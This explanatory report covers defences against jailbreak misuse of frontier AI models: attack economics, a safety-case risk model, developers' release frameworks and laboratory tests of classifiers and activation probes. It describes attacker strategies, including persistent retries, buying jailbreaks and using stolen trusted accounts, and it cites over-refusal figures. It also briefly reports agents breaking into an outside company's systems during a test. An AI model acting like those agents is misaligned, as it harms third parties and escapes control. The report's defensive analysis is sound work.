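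Tests that required more reasoning showed larger losses. In a preliminary experiment on a many-step task, selected jailbreaks reduced the performance of an Opus 4.6 variant by an average of 40%. Breaking into a network is closer to that task than to a multiple-choice test, so the tax may still give some protection against cyberattacks. If these losses reduced the gang's chance of success by the same percentages, a 7.7% loss would lower the most it should pay for a jailbreak from $40,000 to about $35,000, and a 40% loss to $16,000.

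Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of ability when they argue that a frontier model is safe. That seems right, because an attacker can choose the jailbreak that does the least damage, so the average loss across jailbreaks is a poor guide to how capable that attacker's model will be.

### The arithmetic of persistence

The cost of a jailbreak depends partly on how many attempts it takes. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of refusing each harmful request, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it refuses 400 in a row is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. For a model with a 99.99% chance of refusing each request, it is 0.9999⁴⁰⁰, or about 96%. Someone who tried each model ten times would see almost no difference, but a campaign of 400 attempts would very probably succeed against only the first.

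OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's trained refusals stopped 91.5% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once if no other defence stopped them.

Bans raise the cost of each failure. If 2% of attempts lead to a ban, an account has only a 5% chance of surviving 150 attempts (0.98¹⁵⁰), which is strong protection if the attacker has to start again after every ban. But an attacker who can apply the lessons from banned accounts to new ones loses only about three accounts in 150 attempts (150 × 0.02), or $300 if accounts cost $100 each.

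Refusals and bans work better together because every additional attempt gives the developer another chance to ban the account:

| Refusal rate per attempt | Chance that 400 attempts all fail | Average attempts to first success | Average accounts lost by then, at a 2% ban rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.8% | 100 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 67% | 1,000 | 20 |
| 99.99% | 96% | 10,000 | 200 |

If each account costs $100, the attacker spends an average of $200 on replacements in the top row and $20,000 in the bottom one. Identity checks could make each account more expensive, while a reseller could make it cheaper. The attacker's labour may matter more than either. If each attempt takes a specialist ten minutes, 10,000 attempts would take almost a working year, but a program might make that many in a weekend.

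These probabilities and prices are invented, and real attempts are not independent. Suppose 1% of an attacker's possible methods always work and the others never do. Someone testing methods at random would measure a refusal rate of 99%. An attacker who repeated one failed method 400 times would fail every time, but one who tried 400 different methods would have about a 98% chance of finding one that works and could then reuse it successfully every time. A developer therefore can't learn much about a campaign from its refusal rate without also knowing how varied the attempts were.

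The same is true of bans. A developer that recognises the attacker behind a new account can act after one or two requests, which will push the ban rate far above 2%. If it also studies the banned account's logs and blocks the method, the attacker loses the account and the use of some of what they learned.

### From testing effort to an estimate of risk

Developers need to know whether a given amount of trouble for attackers is enough to keep a model safe. One way to argue this is with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases based on inability, which argue that the model could not give dangerous help, from cases based on the measures that control what users can get from it. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer needs the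 second kind. Clymer and colleagues worked through an example with a numerical result.

The hypothetical developer first asks experts for a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team, a group with permission to attack the system, then tries to get the requests answered. Its members can reword the requests, split them up and take them in any order. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. It also records how many requests each member gets answered and how long this takes.

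The developer measures the effect of bans separately because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks and make the results less stable. During the main test, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. Another team tries to get around the identity checks to find out how much time to add. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team cannot try.

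Next, the developer converts time into risk. Its basic equation is

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success.

The last term depends on how long attackers persist and how likely they are to have succeeded by then. Clymer and colleagues write it as ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where p(t) is the chance of success after time t and f(t) describes how many attackers spend that long. Safeguards reduce the risk by delaying the attacker's progress. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests would take r/Q days without safeguards. With them, the attacker needs a further E(r) days to get around the safeguards, and so

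p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q).

For example, suppose that ten novices a year try to make a weapon. Each needs answers to 200 requests, completes five requests a day, and then has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, the requests take 40 days. If half of the novices persist that long, the average is 0.5 successes a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only one novice in ten persists for the full 100 days, the average falls to 0.1. Some novices might have succeeded without the model. If working without it takes 150 days and 4% persist that long, the average would be 0.04. The model therefore contributes 0.1 minus 0.04, or 0.06 successes a year. The developer multiplies this by the expected damage from a success and compares the result with the risk it is prepared to accept.

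In the example safety case, the developer keeps testing after release and has a month to respond when the estimated risk approaches the limit. It can repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still had to complete the rest of their projects.

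### Where the estimate can go wrong

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that a developer can still make each one conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is harder for some assumptions than for others.

In the model, an attacker needs at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm. That assumption may be reasonable for a novice working on a biological weapon, who has to do slow work in the physical world. It fits cyberattacks poorly now that GPT-6.2 Astra has compromised a hardened network in a median of 15.4 hours. A developer that took a month to respond would be far too late. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

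They also assume a fixed number of attempts each year, spread evenly and independent of one another. But news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If one person finds a jailbreak and sells it to 50 others, the buyers also avoid most of the time the red team had to spend. The developer can allow for this by letting its testers use jailbreaks they find online or buy, but the testers can't use one that circulates only among criminals.

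The calculation also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would if the model had no safeguards. Jones and colleagues' experiments with pairs of models give reason to doubt this, since an attacker can take the harmful parts of a task to a weaker model. Another assumption is that attackers aim for a fixed number of answers each day and gain little from extra ones. This fits a person reading laboratory advice better than an AI agent running overnight. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens (small pieces of text).

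The remaining assumption is that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A frontier model might also raise the damage per success by helping an attacker choose a more damaging target. A developer could use a higher damage estimate, but would need some basis for choosing it.

The example also covers only novices, and it requires a red team more skilled than they are. A developer can hire such a team, but would find it much harder to hire one more skilled than a state's intelligence service. The calculation also excludes the well-resourced biology actors who worried Anthropic in June 2026, so a low estimate of novice risk is not evidence that a model is safe against misuse by them.

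Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that combining many cautious assumptions could produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The calculation is still more useful than a refusal rate alone, because the developer must state who the attackers are, how long they will persist and what they could do without the AI model. The estimate for a slow biological project by a novice may be good enough to guide a decision. For a cyberattack by a well-funded group, the developer would need to model the attacker differently and respond within hours.

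## What developers' published plans assume and commit to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a plan for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards and whether those safeguards are good enough to release the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, and OpenAI has had its Preparedness Framework since December 2023. The companies also publish reports on how they applied these plans to particular models, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These documents are evidence of what the companies intend to do, which may differ from what they do.

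The plans share a basic form, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as common practice among its members. A developer first tests whether a model has abilities that could enable severe harm. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers choose safeguards based on threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse the model and how. The forum gives no fixed limit for acceptable risk, which it says depends partly on how the developer offers the model and on "the broader risk landscape".

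### The attackers in the plans

OpenAI's plan for dealing with cyberattacks comes closest to describing a jailbreak campaign. The company assesses risk "at the operation and campaign level". It expects attackers to make repeated attempts, reuse jailbreaks that work, and spread a harmful project over several sessions and accounts. Some may also take over trusted users' accounts. OpenAI considers both small groups and well-resourced ones, and asks how much skill, time and money Astra would save them in causing three kinds of disaster: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

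For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI expects attackers to probe persistently for dual-use information. It worries less about a single dangerous answer getting through, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help as different steps went wrong. It therefore relies on refusals, blocked answers and bans to slow attackers down. OpenAI presents this reasoning as a hypothesis, and it fits novices better than experts, who may be stuck on only one step.

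Anthropic plans for weapon makers with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and for teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers attackers with low to medium resources, so a model could in principle help a state build such weapons without reaching the threshold.

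### What triggers stronger safeguards

Each plan sets capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger protection. The misuse thresholds differ in both subject and precision:

| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. At a higher threshold, it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new one. | No separate threshold |
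| OpenAI | High: a novice could use it to pursue a known pathogen. Critical: an expert could use it to pursue a new one. | Critical: without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. |
| Google | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |

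The *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold, even though Fable 5 launched with unusually wide cyber safeguards. The policy covers only the catastrophic risks that Anthropic considers most important, and the company handles other misuse through its usage policy. The thresholds therefore don't explain why Anthropic made these safeguards so strict, or what would lead it to relax them.

Google also sets alert thresholds below its main ones, meant to warn it that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. When a model triggers an alert, Google works out how close the model is to the main threshold and prepares a response. A new version needs another full assessment if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the original case for release.

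Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgement. OpenAI asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened, while experts supervised without giving it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a copy of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. The operating system attack took 12 hours. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Two products are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious rating when it rated Astra Critical.

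In biology, OpenAI reached the opposite result with less certain tests. It compared Astra with provisional limits on four tasks related to the Critical threshold, and Astra scored below all four. On one task, predicting whether altered viral shells would assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a limit of 0.600, so it would have exceeded a limit of 0.5. OpenAI set the 0.600 limit with advice from internal and external experts. For the three newer tasks, it surveyed 14 outside experts and acknowledged that choosing a limit was difficult.

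### How much protection is enough

Anthropic aimed to make universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 slow and laborious enough to develop that it could catch them in time, not to rule them out. OpenAI takes almost the same position on Astra. It says it is "likely that some such jailbreaks will exist" for any model of this kind, and wants finding one to take considerable time and effort.

This approach gives the developer two chances to stop a campaign: while the attackers are searching for a jailbreak, and after they start using it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a search on the live service takes 30 days and log review usually detects the search within 10. Most attackers would lose their accounts before they found a jailbreak. But an attacker who bought a finished jailbreak would skip the search, leaving the developer only the second chance. The companies' published aims contain no equivalent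 figures. Without a minimum effort for finding a jailbreak or a maximum detection time, outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular jailbreak means that the plan has failed.

Anthropic's policy comes closer to a definition. For weapons that a person with basic training might make, it recommends that every frontier developer show that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". A jailbreak that worked for three days before the developer blocked it would not necessarily violate that standard. Anthropic expects to meet the standard continuously but offers no guarantee against "continually adaptive attackers".

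For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends a stricter standard, under which even well-resourced teams would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. For its own models, it commits only to protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold, applied to a wider range of uses. It does not say, as it does for the lower threshold, that it expects to meet the recommended standard. The policy therefore gives less assurance against these more capable attackers.

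Google will release a model that has reached a misuse threshold if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Tests suggesting that attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards would be one kind of evidence for that judgment. At the main thresholds, Google also prepares a safety case. It lists jailbreak detection and patching among its possible safeguards, so it evidently expects some attacks to work.

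Google may also consider what attackers can already get elsewhere. If another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, Google's release probably adds little risk, since a jailbreak is less useful to an attacker who has a good alternative. That reasoning is sound for a single release. But if five companies offered equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each could correctly argue that improving its own safeguards would hardly inconvenience an attacker, and all five models would stay poorly protected. Anthropic allows similar comparisons, but when one is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk assessment. The trust is an oversight body whose members have no financial stake in the company.

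### OpenAI's decision to release Astra

OpenAI applied its plan under commercial pressure when it released GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and testing.

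OpenAI separately paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. During a cybersecurity test, agents running OpenAI models had broken into an outside company's systems. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted one on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released Astra publicly two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

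OpenAI had required its safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra for the kinds of attack that define the Critical level. Read literally, this is hard to reconcile with the company's view that some universal jailbreaks probably exist, because one of them could enable such an attack. At release, OpenAI judged the safeguards by whether they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That standard allows for some jailbreaks, provided they are hard enough to find and OpenAI can respond in time.

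OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report about the safeguards, and the company's leadership made the final decision. The public version of the report omits details that could help attackers, which is reasonable but prevents outsiders from checking the whole argument. OpenAI's automated tests had found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them.

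OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work and planned to admit more defenders later. The company warned that its safeguards might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including tasks that did not seem related to cybersecurity.

### Trusted access

Anthropic at first considered its Mythos model too dangerous to release, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). In June 2026, it made that level of ability publicly available by releasing one model with two sets of safeguards. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes how anyone could use Fable 5, while Anthropic offered the less restricted Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, where it replaced an earlier preview version.

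The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* lists the same price per token for both versions, so a criminal gang cannot get the less restricted one just by paying more. By September, Anthropic was offering the updated Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

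Anthropic already exempted some users from its classifiers before Mythos. In an earlier account of its safeguards, Anthropic said its staff vetted these users individually, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information. The security check matters because an attacker could use the exemption of an organisation with poor security.

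Organisations can apply for their teams to join OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. The Daybreak Blue level lets vetted users do defensive work that Astra would normally refuse, but individual members must first turn on extra account security. OpenAI is also restricting access for high-risk organisations and countries.

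In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit showing that a flaw was real, while Daybreak Blue completed 92%. For authorised simulated attacks, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%. But Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks, which suggests that membership does not remove every restriction. OpenAI also still monitors members and blocks the most dangerous requests.

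Going by these figures, a stolen Daybreak Blue account could also be useful to an attacker, who might get a working exploit without needing a jailbreak. Admitting more defenders helps them find and repair flaws, but it also creates more accounts that attackers can try to steal. Keeping the programme small may shut out small security companies, which can find it harder than large ones to pass the checks.

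For biology, OpenAI gives vetted organisations access to some higher-risk answers after reviewing the institution and its intended use. It applies a stricter setting to accounts it considers high risk. OpenAI can therefore handle an identical request to the same model in at least three ways, depending on who sends it.

Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that Google released the model to cybersecurity defenders first. This can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to look for them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a trusted access programme called Fairwind, outside testing, account enforcement and how the company judges a jailbreak's severity.

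### When safeguards fail

OpenAI has a team available around the clock to investigate new jailbreaks. When an account looks suspicious, OpenAI can watch it more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or ban the account. These options let OpenAI act before it is certain that someone is an attacker, but it does not publish how much suspicion leads to each response.

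Google may revise its risk assessment or safety case when monitoring reveals a problem after release. Any material change to the safety case goes back to the internal body that approves it. If a model reaches one of the main thresholds and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with governments where doing so would help make frontier AI safer. Both that condition and the words "aims to" leave the company some discretion.

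Anthropic promises not to weaken its overall protections against biological and chemical weapons, although it may replace individual measures. It must also report noteworthy departures from the practices it has described, usually in its next Risk Report, an assessment of its models' dangers published every three to six months. These reports are far too infrequent to stop an attack, but they can help outsiders judge whether the company has kept its commitments.

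Neither Google's framework nor Anthropic's policy specifies a jailbreak finding that would oblige the company to withdraw a released model. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer with a numerical limit on risk and a month to act as it approaches that limit. Google and Anthropic leave more to their judgement at the time. This makes it easier for them to adapt to an unexpected attack, but also to keep a profitable model available.

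### Who sets and checks the standard

Critics object that developers choose the thresholds, run the tests and decide whether their own products pass. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, calls the framework's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Google says "the appropriate governance function" must approve a release but does not name the people or committee responsible. It also acknowledges that its risk assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

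A developer can also change its promises. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a plan for the company and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle.

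Anthropic replies that one company cannot control the total risk from AI, and that if it stopped to improve its safeguards while competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. This is a reason not to promise a unilateral pause, but it does not justify Anthropic judging its own safeguards. Anthropic largely agrees with its critics on that point, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate.

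For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, usually make the final decision. Anthropic must get a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the report omits information that outside researchers would need. A serious jailbreak risk alone would not trigger a review. According to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review since April 2026 and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

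Anthropic's outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish criticism if they protect confidential information. They normally have 30 days to comment after receiving a Risk Report. A review can therefore come after Anthropic has released the model, and reviewers have no power to withdraw the model. OpenAI also brings in outsiders, including four private red-teaming organisations for Astra, but its leadership decides whether their results are good enough.

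California and the European Union have reduced this discretion. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation.

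SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty but lets the developer choose most of what it promises. A developer may comply by setting a low standard and meeting it, but can be fined for missing a high one, so companies have some reason to keep ambitious goals out of the legally binding document. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary.

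The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers can show that they comply by following an accompanying code of practice, which includes sending their safety framework and reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can therefore challenge a developer's view that its safeguards are adequate, although the law does not specify how hard jailbreaks must be to find.

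### A gap between plan and practice

A developer's practice can depart far from its plan, as it did with Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical weapons. The company's policy still commits it to classifiers at least as robust as the ones it introduced in May 2025, but some contractors' traffic bypassed the filters for the next eleven months. During that period, Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy, assessing the dangers of its models given the safeguards in place.

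Anthropic disclosed the gap in its second Risk Report. The report came out on 14 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known types of biological and chemical weapon. Anthropic still rated that risk no higher than "low".

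In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The company's policy does commit it to reporting important departures from its safeguards, so the disclosure is some evidence that it takes that commitment seriously. But Anthropic can report a problem only after someone has found it. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review concentrates on whether the company followed its procedures and might not reveal that a classifier was missing some of the traffic.

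## Laboratory tests of the main defences

Developers' plans depend heavily on safety classifiers and the model's own safety training, both of which act while a user waits for an answer. Developers can measure these defences more exactly in a laboratory than on a live service, because they can run the same attacks against two versions of a safeguard with the other layers switched off. They also have to count the harmless requests each version blocks, since a model that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test.

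### From written rules to a classifier

A classifier learns from examples, but a developer presumably has few real requests for help with chemical weapons to train it on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic uses language models to write the examples. The process starts with a constitution, a list of rules in plain English about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include school chemistry and lists of common medicines. Without the harmless categories, a classifier might learn to block all chemistry.

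A model that has not been trained to refuse writes requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Anthropic expands the set by translating and rewording the examples and combining them with known jailbreaks, and it has a model write new jailbreaks. It then adds ordinary conversations as further harmless examples and trains two language models on the result, one to judge requests and one to judge answers. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the rules and repeat the process.

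The answer classifier has to decide before it has the whole answer, since users expect to read along as the model writes. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once an estimate passes a set limit. Early in training, each estimate counts separately. Anthropic then gradually shifts the emphasis to the highest estimate so far:

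training score = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far,

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. This matches real use, because one high estimate ends the answer and a later low one can't bring it back.

### The first results

Sharma and colleagues used this method to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. They tested it on jailbreak attempts using techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. About 86% of the attempts succeeded against the model alone, and fewer than 5% with the classifiers running. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running the model with them took 23.7% more compute.

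In another comparison, the model's own refusals contributed little at the time. The researchers used a random tenth of the prompts people had written to attack an earlier prototype. A version of the model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because the attackers had altered many questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Safety training reduced this to 14%. A request classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

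By Anthropic's estimate, people had attacked that prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to sell. The evidence that skilled people struggled to beat these classifiers therefore came from a different system than the evidence that they were practical to deploy. The rate of wrongful refusals also depended on how much the rules covered. When the researchers applied the more practical design to the prototype's rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrongly blocked about 1.74% of real traffic.

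One tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software that would have affected even a perfect classifier. The error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### Reading the question with the answer

The original design used separate classifiers for the request and the answer, so neither saw the whole exchange, and better training could not easily fix this weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found jailbreaks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless by itself.

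The jailbreak tax, the loss of capability a jailbreak causes, varied widely across these attacks. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions without a jailbreak, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the request first, then keeps checking the answer alongside the request as the answer grows. It can reuse most of its earlier calculations instead of reprocessing the whole conversation each time. But it took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair of classifiers, because a larger model checked every answer.

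Anthropic compared the designs by paying people to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A program scored each answer by how many important points it shared with answers from a model without safeguards. The researchers called a jailbreak high-risk if it scored at least half as high as that model on more than five of the eight questions. Testers found 13 such jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier.

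That is about half the older design's rate, but the counts are small. At the older rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks on average, so finding only two could easily have been luck. The time needed is more encouraging. On the older design, four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own account. Only one did so on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, though a single case can't establish a typical time.

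### A cheap probe before a stronger classifier

Nearly all the traffic on a popular service is harmless, so running an expensive classifier on every exchange wastes most of the money. Cunningham and colleagues next put a smaller classifier in front of the expensive one. The small classifier checked everything and passed on about 10% of traffic for a closer look. It cost about a third as much to run, so the total was roughly

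1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43

of the cost of running the larger classifier on everything. A newer model and more efficient software reduced the cost further, to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's.

In this arrangement, the larger classifier checks only what the small one flags. If the small classifier wrongly flags a recipe for lemon tart, the larger one can clear it without the user noticing, so the developer can make the small classifier very sensitive. But if the small classifier misses an attack, the larger one never checks it, so the pair can't catch more attacks than the small classifier flags.

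The final version replaced the small classifier with an activation probe. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has worked out so far. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

probe score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b,

where the a's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. A high score means that the pattern resembles harmful conversations in the training data. The main model has already calculated the activations, so the probe needs little more than this sum. For one of Google's downloadable models, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate language model would take about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

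A single odd word can produce a high score, so the researchers trained the probe on the average score over 16 tokens. The training labels also applied only to whole exchanges. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards giving that paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the places where the probe assigned the highest probability of harm. The probe could then rate the opening as harmless without a large penalty, but it was penalised heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless answer.

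On about 7,000 exchanges written by human attackers, the best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, presumably because the probe uses the main model's internal signals while the classifiers work from the text. This is evidence that adding a different kind of layer to a defence in depth can give more protection than adding another of the same kind. The researchers chose how to weight the combination using the test data itself, which tends to make results look better than they are, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

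In the version meant for everyday use, the probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a limit, a larger classifier examines the exchange too, and the system blocks it or lets it through according to a weighted average of the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran this version alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, recording what it would have blocked. The table compares it with the earlier designs:

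| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

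The fall in cost is by far the clearest result. If the older design raised the cost of running a model by about the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final one would raise it by less than 1%. The improvement in false positives is smaller than the comparison with the 2025 study suggests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final design's 0.05% with that study's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, and two of the newer designs refused fewer than the final one.

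The evidence on robustness is promising but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and no universal one. At the older design's rate, they would have found between three and four high-risk jailbreaks. But the tests of the two designs also differed in the questions, the payments and the model that the classifiers protected. The version with two classifiers had also seemed free of universal jailbreaks until experts outside the bounty programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

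OpenAI uses a similar arrangement on GPT-6 Astra. Fast classifiers identify conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a specially trained reasoning model decides which answers to block. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs activation probes that pause an answer partway while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The answer resumes if it isn't, so a false alarm from the probe causes a short delay, which is much easier to accept than a refusal.

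### The safety margin on Fable 5

A classifier produces a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold at which it blocks. In a hypothetical example, a million requests include 100 harmful ones. A high threshold might stop 80 of these and block 100 harmless requests by mistake, while a low threshold might stop 98 and block 20,000 harmless ones. Stopping a few more harmful requests typically means blocking many more harmless ones when harmful requests are rare and some harmless requests look much like them.

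Anthropic accepted a major drawback of this kind to release Fable 5 sooner. It describes the model's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones with wider coverage. They check both requests and answers, and cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. In one of Anthropic's tests, they prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on a range of offensive hacking tasks.

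The wide margin also limits what a minor jailbreak can achieve, since an attacker who wants help with a real intrusion has to lower the classifier's score much further. This protection is weaker if a jailbreak completely hides the nature of a request, because the classifier may then score a dangerous request as low as a question about gardening.

Anthropic presented the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 as a much better experience than a refusal, and for most users it probably was. Users received a notice of each fallback, from which an attacker could also learn which attempts the classifier caught. The attacker couldn't learn from the notice how close each attempt came to passing, the information that made filters so easy to beat in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues.

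The launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests in the study by Cunningham and colleagues, because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and blocks were randomly distributed, a 5% session rate would mean that about 0.26% of requests triggered the fallback, roughly five times the rate in the study. Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that they were less accurate.

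Some users also saw far more fallbacks than average. A novelist might never have seen one, while a biologist would have seen one on almost every professional question. The broad biology block also caught everyday questions about lab results and symptoms. After the June suspension, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

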